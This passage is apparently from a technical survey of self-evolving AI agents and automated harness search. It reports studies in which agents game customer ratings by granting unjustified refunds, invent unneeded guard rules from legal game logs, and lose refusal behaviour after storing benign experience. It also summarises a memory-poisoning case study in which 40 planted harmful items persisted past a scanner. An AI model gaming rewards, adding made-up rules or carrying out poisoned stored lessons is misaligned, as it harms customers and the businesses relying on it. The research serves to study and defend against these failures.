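When an agent misjudges one task, the damage is usually limited to that task. If it stores the misjudgement in the bank as a lesson, later runs retrieve the lesson and act on it, and their results then count as evidence about whether it works. Other agents may also copy the lesson. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, concludes that even legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely, or gives it more authority, than the original situation justified.

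### How one bad entry spreads

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent keeps a strategy bank and judges each conversation by the customer's rating. A customer makes an unreasonable demand, the agent gives a $40 refund, and the customer leaves a top rating, so the agent stores the lesson "offer a refund to an unhappy customer".

The agent retrieves this lesson for the next 20 complaints and offers a refund each time, although only five of the customers are entitled to one. Eighteen customers leave a high rating, so the entry has a success rate of 0.90. An older entry, which advises the agent to explain the returns policy and offer a replacement, has a rate of 0.70. Sarukkai and colleagues' quality score would favour the refund entry. EvoLib's comparison of attempts with and without an entry would also favour it if the ratings without it averaged 0.70, because $\log(0.90/0.70)$ is about 0.25.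 Neither calculation includes the $600 that the shop paid to the 15 customers who weren't entitled to refunds.

The agent now rarely uses the older entry, so it gathers little new evidence about how many customers would have accepted a replacement. Later, the bank merges the refund entry with one about late parcels, and the shop copies the whole bank to an agent that sells $400 plane tickets. If somebody notices the problem and deletes the original refund entry, the merged rule and the copied bank remain.

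*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in a simulated service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B. The agent handled 100 rounds of conversation, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten queries are too few to show how common such collapses are, but a safety check at round 50 would have missed this one.

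### Rules for failures that never happened

The refund lesson at least began with a real event. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a meta agent that studies a single failed run can't tell a random slip from a lasting fault, and may add an unnecessary rule. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case, with no failure at all.

One experiment used a simple board game whose logs mark every move as legal or illegal. Five language models read logs of 12 games and chose which guards to add to the harness. One guard blocked a "special-rule violation", meaning an illegal version of castling, a chess move. The game's move generator can't produce that move, so the guard was useless unless the researchers inserted a violation by hand. Each condition had 60 runs.

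When the logs contained a real violation, all 60 runs added the guard. When every move was legal and the games had no obvious pattern, none did. But when every move was legal and a few games happened to repeat a square, 15 of 60 runs added the guard. The models cited the repeated moves as a likely violation, even though the logs marked them as legal and the game has no rule against repetition. They seem to have applied something like the chess rule about repeated positions. Three other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, led to no false guards in 180 runs. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases and two models never made the mistake, so the 25 per cent average is a poor guide to any particular model.

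Wang and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt, and either one reduced the number of false guards from 15 to zero. The first added a sentence stating that the list of rules was complete. The second used a neutral instruction in place of one that described the games as failing.

A neutral instruction was not enough when the models worked in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. The loop accepted any edit that didn't lower the score, and the false guard had no effect on the score. The guard was present in one of 60 harnesses after the first round and in 11 after the fourth, which is a chance of about 5 per cent per round. If that chance stayed the same for every model, the share of harnesses with the guard after $k$ rounds would be

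$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

or about 19 per cent after four rounds and 64 per cent after 20. The long-run figure would probably be lower, because two of the five models accounted for ten of the 11 cases.

A stricter rule, which accepted only edits that raised the score, rejected the false guard when a model proposed it alone. In two of 60 runs, however, it accepted the guard as part of a batch that also contained real repairs. The gate in Self-Harness could also accept a false guard this way, since it evaluates each edit as a whole. The best rule in the experiment accepted a guard only if the model cited a failure that the guard demonstrably prevented. It rejected every false guard and accepted the real repairs in all 60 runs.

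That rule needs a program that can confirm the cited failure. This is easy in a board game but much harder when the supposed failure is that a customer felt confused. HarnessBank's activation gate requires only that the new code take effect at least once, and it would probably have caught this guard too. The false guard was harmless in the game because it never blocked a legal move, but a needless rule in a working harness might block legitimate actions.

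### Why instruction files keep growing

Rules also accumulate, even when there was a good reason to add each one. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and other coding agents have similar files. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 GitHub repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file grew by 226 per cent over its lifetime.

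Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions were lost in mass rewrites, which cut at least three-quarters of a file. The files then started growing again. In 52 files that Chakrabarti tracked through a first rewrite, the number of instructions rose by 2.8 per cent with each saved change before the rewrite and by 4.8 per cent after it.

Maintainers deleted old instructions less often than new ones, and the chance of deletion halved about every three changes. The opposite would be true if rules were deleted mainly because they had gone out of date. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a rule is there and then don't dare to remove it. Testing the rules one by one doesn't solve this, because two rules may prevent the same failure, so that either can be removed but not both. The median file had 39 instructions, so a complete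 check would involve $2^{39}$, or about 550 billion, combinations. Chakrabarti's model implies that about three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually, so a file that gains four instructions with each change would keep about three of them until the next mass rewrite.

Chakrabarti's remedy is to give each instruction a comment that the next editor can read but the working agent can't. The comment records the failure that prompted the rule, the suspected cause and whether the rule helped. To test this, Chakrabarti had agents reconstruct hidden sets of writing requirements, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, from vague reports of what had gone wrong. After 51 rounds, the instruction lists without comments were 211 per cent longer than the reference lists, while those with comments were 1.4 per cent longer. But the comments didn't help the agents find the right rules.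 Lists with and without comments both met 44 per cent of the requirements, compared with about 86 per cent for the reference lists.

Better models may make the problem worse. In a shorter test without comments, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up with lists that were 68 per cent too long, while the much stronger Opus 5 ended up with lists that were 572 per cent too long. Comments helped Opus 5 the most.

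Chakrabarti also tried the remedy on instruction files from 11 real repositories, using comments that a model had reconstructed from the project history.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Share of instructions followed in test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| After an agent pruned it without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
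| After an agent pruned it with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Pruning no longer did damage, which was the main benefit. The improvement over the original file was only about two points, and the file was still long. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and never deleting safety rules automatically, because an automatic editor will sometimes remove a rule that still matters.

The evidence on whether instruction files help is mixed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes an ETH Zurich study in which the files tended to lower success on Python tasks and raised costs by more than 20 per cent. Chakrabarti cites other research in which agents given such files ran faster and produced less text.

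An old instruction can also become false when the code changes, even though its wording stays the same. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as a command but describes how the code worked when someone wrote the line. Claude Code puts the whole instruction file near the start of the prompt, with a direction to follow it exactly. The model sees the current code only when it opens a source file, after it has already read the instruction that contradicts it.

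### Interference from new tools and skills

An agent can also get worse at old tasks simply because it has more to choose from, even when everything in its bank is correct and up to date. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 802 tasks in which the model stays the same while its stock of tools, skills or specialist helper agents grows in stages. Everything an agent needs for an earlier task remains available later.

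Performance on earlier tasks still fell, in relative terms, by 12.1 per cent with more tools, 13.8 per cent with more skills and 46.4 per cent with more helper agents. The 46.4 per cent fall involves few tasks, because the agents that had to work through helpers solved fewer than one task in ten to begin with.

A larger catalogue also had benefits. On a set of business workflows, an agent running on GPT-5 solved 26.0 per cent of the tasks when it had only the tools the benchmark listed as necessary for each. With the full catalogue it solved 30.2 per cent, but used almost three times as many tokens. The extra tools apparently provided other ways to solve tasks, even though they made some earlier tasks harder. Extra skills made no overall difference, and the agents running on GPT-5 used almost none of the available skills.

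Stored experience helped on some tasks but not others. On the business workflows, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 30.2 to 36.9 per cent, and another memory system, MemToolAgent, raised it to 38.6. On a second, harder set of only 63 tasks, both scored slightly below the agent with no stored experience, by about one task each. More detail in the memory could also cancel the benefit. When Ke and colleagues added full tool descriptions to ReasoningBank's entries, its success rate on the workflows dropped to 30.3 per cent.

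Methods that protected old abilities sometimes made it harder to learn new ones. Meta-Harness and the prompt-editing method GEPA improved performance on earlier tasks as the tool catalogue grew, but on the harder set their performance on new tasks fell by 11 and 28 per cent respectively.

Ke and colleagues also had the agent practise with only the tools each task needed, then tested it with the full catalogue. MemToolAgent did about as well as before, at 39.1 per cent, and took 17.9 hours instead of 23.9. A similar restriction on skills also saved time for GEPA but lowered its success rate by a percentage point. Neither restriction clearly reduced the interference. The benchmark also never changes or removes a tool, so it doesn't test what happens when stored advice refers to one that now works differently.

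### Safety drift without an attacker

Agents mostly learn from successful experience how to finish tasks, but they should refuse harmful ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated household chores. They then measured how many harmful requests the agents carried out. In the main experiment, the agents used Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable procedures from past tasks. The table shows the share of harmful requests carried out before and after this experience.

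| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
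| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 comparisons showed a change in the same direction. Some of the changes are small, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. With ReasoningBank, which kept adding lessons during the test, the rates rose early and never returned to their starting level.

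Zhao and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt alone would have the same effect by replacing the stored experience with extra system instructions of equal length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the harmful requests on BrowserART, compared with 37 per cent at the start and 51 per cent with ReasoningBank's lessons. The increase therefore came from the content of the experience. Retrieving more entries at once made the agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless.

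Part of the change was an improvement in ability. Zhao and colleagues found that in roughly 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases that had gone from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the experience had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. In these cases the agent may have been safe before only because it couldn't complete the task. Most of the other cases involved general habits of carrying on to the next step, or actions, such as lighting a flame, that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

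Shao and colleagues found a larger change in a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary bugs from SWE-bench Verified and condensed what it learned into strategies. Beforehand, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful programs. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

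In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, a shortcut had earned good feedback, and the agent then faced a case where the shortcut was wrong. One medical agent had learned to reassure people and suggest deep breathing, and gave the same advice to somebody who had been shot. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases when given these histories, but never did so without them. Because the histories were designed to encourage the shortcut, the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

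The remedy was a line in the prompt saying that the memories were only for reference and that the agent must decide for itself. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, which recovered a little over a quarter of the loss. In the 40 cases, the average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but its effect is far too weak to rely on.

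Zhao and colleagues tried storing examples of refusals alongside the other experience. This largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then refused more legitimate requests and completed fewer harmless tasks. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

Stored workflows and tools can also become less safe. Shao and colleagues used AFlow to improve a workflow on ordinary programming problems. The best version generated three answers and had a model combine them or choose one. On requests for harmful code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, because the model in the final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. Adding a safety instruction to that step raised the rate only to 13.1 per cent.

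To test tool reuse, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the agent to build a tool, and the second called for a similar tool in a situation where security mattered. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. In a separate example, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning new tools for vulnerabilities and checking them again before each reuse, but they didn't test this.

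### Contaminated experience

If an agent without a lasting memory reads a malicious instruction on a web page, the effect normally ends with the session. An agent that learns from experience may save the instruction as a lesson or build it into a tool. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can make the problem permanent. The attacker no longer needs access, because the agent retrieves the bad entry on its own. The entry may also influence which new lessons the agent accepts, and agents that share a bank can pass it on to each other.

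In a case study of Hermes, an open-source framework for agents that improve themselves, Lin and colleagues tried to plant 40 harmful items through the agent's own learning process, and all 40 persisted. Hermes has a security scanner, but it blocked only one of the items on that route. A scanner that checks what users install may therefore miss what an agent writes for itself. The persistence of all 40 items doesn't establish that each would later have caused harm.

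Removing a bad entry is harder than showing that one can get in, because an attack needs only one working route, while a repair has to reach every place where the entry might still have an effect. In the refund example, those places are the original lesson, the merged rule, the ticket agent's copy and any code that the agents wrote by following the lesson. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing material derived from a bad entry, or on whether an unsafe influence returns once the agent starts learning again. Testing only whether the next bad action is blocked doesn't settle either question.

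### Scores that outlive the rules

An archive can mislead a search even if every score was correct when the evaluation harness recorded it. Chen and colleagues point out that passing a check shows only that an update complied with the rules at the time. No experiment seems to have measured how much damage outdated scores do.

Suppose an archive contains two designs for a customer-service agent, each tested on 100 tasks. Design A completed 80 and Design B completed 72. The company then forbids refunds above $50 without a manager's approval. Fifteen of A's successes and two of B's involved refunds that this rule forbids, so their scores would now be 65 and 70. The archive still lists the old scores, which rank A above B.

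A search that prefers high scores will keep building on A, although B is now better. Using the score-based part of HarnessFlow's formula, with $\tau$ at 0.05, it would have an 83 per cent chance of choosing A over B, compared with 27 per cent if the scores were corrected. An acceptance gate could make things worse by comparing new candidates with A's old score. A design that completed 75 tasks without breaking the new rule would be better than both A and B, but the gate would reject it for scoring less than 80.

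If the archive includes execution traces, the company can look for forbidden refunds and correct the old scores without running the agents again. The corrected scores are only estimates, because an agent that knew about the new rule might have found another way to help the customer. To compare the archived designs reliably, the company has to re-test them under the current rules, with their current strategy banks. Even if the rules haven't changed, an old safety score may no longer apply once the bank has grown, as happened with the coding agent that stored strategies from fixing bugs.

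## Do the discovered designs perform better on tasks the search never saw?

The design that wins a search is often partly lucky, so even an up-to-date score can mislead, and researchers have to test the design on tasks the search didn't use. Most discovered designs still beat the design the search started from on new tasks of the same kind, though usually by less than on the search tasks. The gain often shrinks to a point or less on different benchmarks, and in one comparison on command-line tasks it disappeared even on new tasks from the same benchmark.

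### How much of a winning score is luck?

Suppose a search produces 60 candidates that are all equally good. Each has a true success rate of 60 per cent, and the evaluation harness scores each one on 50 tasks. If the results are independent, a candidate's score has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}}\approx 0.069$$

or about seven percentage points. The highest of 60 values from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.32 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winner is therefore

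$$0.60+2.32\times 0.069\approx 0.76$$

The search would appear to have found a 16-point improvement even though all the candidates are equally good. Adding tasks reduces this error slowly. The winner would score about 68 per cent with 200 tasks and about 65 per cent with 500.

In a real search, the error is usually smaller. Candidates descend from one another and run on the same tasks, so their scores tend to be correlated. Some candidates are also better than others, so the winner's lead is only partly luck.

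An acceptance gate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. HarnessBank's significance gate, for example, passes a useless edit about 2.5 per cent of the time. If a search proposes 40 useless edits, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-0.025)^{40}\approx 0.64$$

Bringing that chance down to 5 per cent would require raising the gate's threshold from $z = 1.96$ to about 3.0. In the earlier example with 40 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.20, an edit would then need to gain almost 10 points to pass, instead of about 6.

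A winning design's score may be partly due to luck, which researchers can mostly correct for by running the design again on the same tasks. A design can also fit the search tasks too closely, which is harder to detect. For instance, it might tell the agent to check for a software library that several of those tasks happen to need. Such a design will keep scoring well on repeated runs of the same tasks, so researchers need to test it on new ones to find the problem.

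A validation set gives limited protection because the search uses it repeatedly. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues report that the final harness improved on both the search and validation tasks for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Their gate uses both sets of tasks, so some of the improvement comes from selection. The largest gain, from 44.4 to 85.0 per cent for GLM-5 on AppWorld, is too big for selection alone to explain. The smaller gains need to be tested on tasks the gate didn't use.

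### Searching compared with trying again

A search also has to beat the simpler option of spending the same money on letting the agent attempt each task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier papers left out this comparison. They ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 command-line tasks that Lee and colleagues used for Meta-Harness.

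Every method had a budget of five attempts per task and started from the same minimal harness, which gives the model a command line and nothing else:

- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** also makes five attempts, but the agent sees a summary of the previous attempt before each new one.
- **Harness evolution** searches for one harness to use on all the tasks. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts every task once, and a meta agent then revises the harness.
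- **Harness scaling** revises the harness separately for each task, after each attempt at that task.

For harness evolution, the researchers used a published method called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). They turned off the part that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere, so that any gain would come from the search.

In one set of runs, the methods had no access to the benchmark's test results, so the model had to use its own judgment to choose among its attempts or revise the harness. In another set, the methods used the test results to revise the harness and select successful attempts. The table shows the average over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

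| Method | Without test results | With test results, one final answer | With test results, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution beat only the starting harness in every column, and it came last when it had no test results. With GPT-5.4, it lowered the score from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent, so a meta agent relying only on its own judgement can damage a harness that worked well.

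Wang and colleagues then tested whether an evolved harness works on new tasks. They divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test, and gave the search the test results for its own 45 tasks. On the 34 held-out tasks, the average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The researchers conclude that harness evolution had found shortcuts for particular tasks, and that most of its apparent benefit came from making several attempts.

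### How far does this result reach?

The 82.0 per cent for parallel sampling counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passes the benchmark's tests. The method therefore relies on tests for the task it is trying to solve, which an agent rarely has. A developer with a new bug, for example, doesn't have hidden tests to identify the correct fix. The 69.7 per cent for harness evolution comes from a single attempt with the chosen harness. When both methods can count any of five attempts, the gap shrinks from 12 points to three.

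The runs without test results better show how sampling would perform in ordinary use, where the model has to choose among its own answers. But they put the search at a disadvantage, because a company that runs a search normally has some graded tasks to guide it, even if it has no answers for later tasks. The most useful comparison would let the search learn from graded tasks, then compare its harness with parallel sampling on new tasks where neither has the answers. Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison, but their other results suggest that sampling might still do better, since it gained four points without test results and the evolved harness gained nothing on the held-out tasks.

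Matching the budgets on a benchmark also ignores how long a company will use the harness. A search pays for its attempts once, whereas sampling pays for extra attempts on every new task. If the search uses $R$ attempts and sampling makes $k$ attempts per task, the search becomes cheaper after

$$N=\frac{R}{k-1}$$

new tasks. Five rounds on 89 tasks come to 445 attempts, so compared with sampling five times, the search would be cheaper after about 111 tasks, ignoring the cost of the meta agent. This matters only if the new harness is actually better, and in the held-out test it wasn't.

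However, that test had only 34 tasks with two runs of each, so it could easily have missed a real gain of about five points. The search was also short. It gave each harness one attempt per task and used only ten tasks to choose the winner. By comparison, a typical Meta-Harness search tries about 60 candidates, and HarnessFlow runs each of its candidates five times. A different method or a longer search might have found something better, although a longer search also has more chances to pick a harness that scored well by luck.

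Other designs have helped on new tasks, including HarnessFlow's and the Meta-Harness designs for text classification and maths. The maths design also helped models that the search hadn't used. These results show that searches don't always just memorise their tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about Terminal-Bench itself. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 command-line tasks, so their paper has no held-out result to compare with the flat one.

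### New tasks and new benchmarks

A harness can work on new tasks from a familiar benchmark and still fail on a different benchmark. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) ran five search methods, including Meta-Harness and their own, on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. They then tested each final harness on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents. All the methods started from the same harness and had the same number of candidates, and every harness used Claude Opus 4.8 to do the tasks.

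| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | New legal tasks | Average on the other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method improved on the new legal tasks, by between 1.6 and 2.3 points, so the searches had found improvements that applied beyond the tasks they saw. But on the other benchmarks, the four earlier methods ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of 1.7. Those methods seem to have adapted mostly to Harvey LAB itself, such as to its format or to what its grader rewards.

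Only RRSI (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement) made a clear gain on the other benchmarks, and it had one of the smallest gains on its search tasks. In statistics, regularisation limits a method to stop it from fitting noise. RRSI limits both what the meta agent can propose and what the search will accept.

On the proposal side, the meta agent can combine several edits in one candidate early in the search but fewer later on. In round $t$ of a search with $T$ rounds, the limit is

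$$b_t=b_{\min}+(b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

rounded to a whole number. If the limit starts at five edits and ends at one, it is three at the halfway point. With fewer edits in each candidate, it is easier to tell which one made the difference. The meta agent also sees a record of what earlier rounds tried, so that it doesn't keep testing ideas that have already failed. If the search stalls, it has to spend part of its allowance on parts of the harness that it hasn't yet changed.

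On the acceptance side, Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that proposes the edits, also reviews each one before the evaluation and rejects anything specific to the benchmark, such as a task name or an answer. To estimate how much scores vary by luck, Xia and colleagues first run the unchanged harness several times. A candidate can't replace the current harness if its score is further below the best so far than this variation would explain. A candidate that scores clearly higher must also justify any extra cost:

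$$\Delta C\le \beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta S$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the relative increase in tokens and $\Delta S$ is the gain in score. The constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set how large a token increase the search allows. The search also marks parts of the harness that have stopped producing gains, and the meta agent can delete them.

The researchers tested whether these limits mattered by removing one or both kinds. Without any limits, the search scored 92.8 on its own tasks but only 40.3 on the other benchmarks, and the harness used 3.80 million tokens per attempt. The score on the other benchmarks was 41.0 with only the proposal limits and 41.9 with only the acceptance limits. With both, it was 43.6, and the harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt.

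These are good reasons to limit a search if people will use the harness on varied work, but the case is weaker for a team that does only one kind of work. On new legal tasks, RRSI and Meta-Harness both scored 89.2, and an unlimited search scored 88.9. The limits mainly save such a team tokens.

The RRSI harness also uses 55 per cent more tokens than the starting harness's 1.56 million. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from this extra computation. They compare RRSI with other searches, but their main comparison doesn't include the starting harness given the same extra tokens, so Wang and colleagues' objection still applies.

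RRSI also improved scores on unseen tasks in other fields, but these gains are smaller or less certain. After a search on Terminal-Bench, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 82.0 to 83.8 per cent, or about nine more bugs fixed out of 500. In engineering design, a search on one benchmark raised the score on another by 4.3 points. Simulators grade those designs, so the agent couldn't have gained by writing in a style that language-model graders score highly.

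### A search set from somewhere else

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, kept the benchmarks out of the search entirely. They built 2,000 new tasks from public sources such as GitHub, Kaggle and the Linux kernel documentation. People reviewed each task, and a language model removed any that closely resembled a benchmark task. The searches used 120 tasks similar in type to those in Terminal-Bench and 120 similar in type to those in SWE-bench.

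The method divides the harness into five modules: the main loop, tool use, command output handling, prompt management, and the check that the task is finished. It improves each module separately, then combines the results and looks for conflicts. For each task, the meta agent compares successful attempts with failed ones, and it prioritizes faults that appear in several tasks. This makes it less likely to write a rule for a single unlucky run.

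With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, the results were as follows.

| Tasks used in the search | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 47.6% | 73.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Repository bugs | 49.4% | 76.4% |

Both searches helped on both benchmarks, and each helped most on the type of task used in its search. Wu and colleagues also ran Meta-Harness and AHE on their new command-line tasks with a matched budget. On Terminal-Bench, Meta-Harness scored 49.4 per cent and AHE scored 49.8 per cent.

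The agent attempted each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks three times, for a total of 267 attempts. The starting harness succeeded in 127 of them, Meta-Harness in 132, AHE in 133 and ModularRSI in 140. ModularRSI's lead over Meta-Harness is eight attempts, which is too few to show that it is the better method. The SWE-bench gains are more convincing because three attempts at 500 bugs give 1,500 results. The experiment is still useful evidence that a search can improve a harness without seeing any of the benchmark, which is harder than improving it on a random held-out part of the benchmark.

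Neither RRSI nor ModularRSI has been tested independently. In both papers, the researchers ran the rival methods themselves and had more reason to tune their own.

### What does a gate buy?

The bug-fixing experiment by Shah and Kathrotia is a small test of whether an ungated search overfits. In one version, the meta agent changed one file at a time, and each edit had to pass a gate that limited tokens and rejected regressions. In another, it rewrote all four files at once with no gate or token limit. The researchers tested the resulting harnesses on 40 new bugs, first with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model used in the search, and then with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

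| Harness | Solved with Flash | Tokens per bug with Flash | Solved with Argon | Tokens per bug with Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 | 140,400 |
| Ungated rewrite | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 | 284,700 |
| Gated edits | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 | 64,800 |

With Flash, the ungated rewrite solved one more bug than the gated version, so the experiment gives no evidence that gated editing produced a more accurate agent. The ungated rewrite also did not overfit in the usual way. It solved seven of 20 bugs from the project used in the search and ten of 20 from a project not used in the search.

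The large difference was in token use. The rewrite raised the limit on turns from 12 to 28 and let old file contents and command output pile up in the prompt. One attempt used more than 2.8 million tokens. The gated version kept the limit at 12, kept only the beginning and end of old output, and showed large files a section at a time. It solved almost as many bugs with about a tenth of the tokens. With Argon it solved three more than the rewrite, but a difference of three bugs out of 40 could easily be luck.

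The two searches differed in more than the gate. The gated one ran 100 attempts, the ungated one ran 24, and only the gated one encouraged saving tokens. A full rewrite with a token limit might have used just as few tokens. Shah and Kathrotia also cite an experiment from ModularRSI in which changing every module at once produced a worse harness than the original on held-out command-line tasks. Their own rewrite started from a 142-line program with obvious faults, so it had much less working code to break.

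### What do meta agents actually change?

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents improve other agents. It keeps every version of the harness, limits how many evaluations the meta agent can run, and prevents the meta agent from reading the held-out tasks. The main study compared eight set-ups on five benchmarks, with three searches for each combination. Each search could run eight evaluations, and the task agent always used GPT-4.1 mini.

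The set-up that did best on average used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the meta agent, with a full set of tools and a library of common agent designs. It helped a lot on tasks that require tools. The score rose from 0.38 to 0.55 on simulated customer service in a shop, and from 0.61 to 0.73 on factual questions. On GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, it rose from 0.07 to 0.26, but GAIA had no separate test set, so that gain is probably somewhat inflated. The score rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 on science questions, and fell from 0.87 to 0.86 on competition maths. Larger budgets of up to 32 evaluations made no difference to science or maths. A harness may not help much when a question mostly tests the model's knowledge and reasoning.

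The researchers also had a model label the changes made between evaluations. After the first evaluation, meta agents tried changing the prompt more than half the time, whatever the task. They often began with something more ambitious, such as a new tool or a different workflow, and went back to editing prompts when it didn't help. This habit may lower scores. A version of the meta agent that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings averaged 0.54 over the five benchmarks, compared with 0.61 for the best set-up. GEPA, which is limited to the same changes, also averaged 0.54. Part of the difference may come from the library of designs, since the restricted version also differed from the full one in other ways.

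Only some of these harnesses transferred well to other models. The best customer-service harness raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.55 to 0.79 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.59 to 0.81. The best GAIA harness from the same meta agent raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.15 to 0.22 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.26 to 0.21.

Moving a design to another task was riskier. In a separate study, one search raised a simple agent's score on GAIA by nearly six points but lowered its score on factual questions by almost 18. The meta agent had added a tool that verified answers in several steps, which helped with research questions but hurt performance when the agent only had to look up a fact.

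A search can fix a real bug without improving the score. Ursekar and colleagues ran three searches on the hand-built harness Terminus-KIRA, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and the original 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Two of the searches found a fault that had caused 11 of the 41 crashes. One of these two cut the number of crashes and time-outs to 27 but solved only as many tasks as before, because its other changes broke some tasks that had worked. The search that solved the most tasks, 33 instead of 27, shortened the prompts and never fixed the fault. Each search was run only once and scored on the same tasks it had used for searching, so the six extra tasks are weak evidence of a better harness.

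### Which models benefit?

A stored lesson or a new tool helps only if the task agent uses it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied seven models and measured the ability to write a useful update separately from the ability to benefit from one. They varied the meta agent while keeping the task agents the same, then did the reverse. The agents worked through tasks in batches, and the harness changed only after each batch. Each score therefore reflects lessons from earlier tasks only, which is another way to avoid testing an agent on tasks that shaped its harness.

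The choice of meta agent made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst meta agents differed by at most 3.1 points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents use written procedures. For one task, both models wrote procedures with essentially the same steps, and the task agent succeeded with either one.

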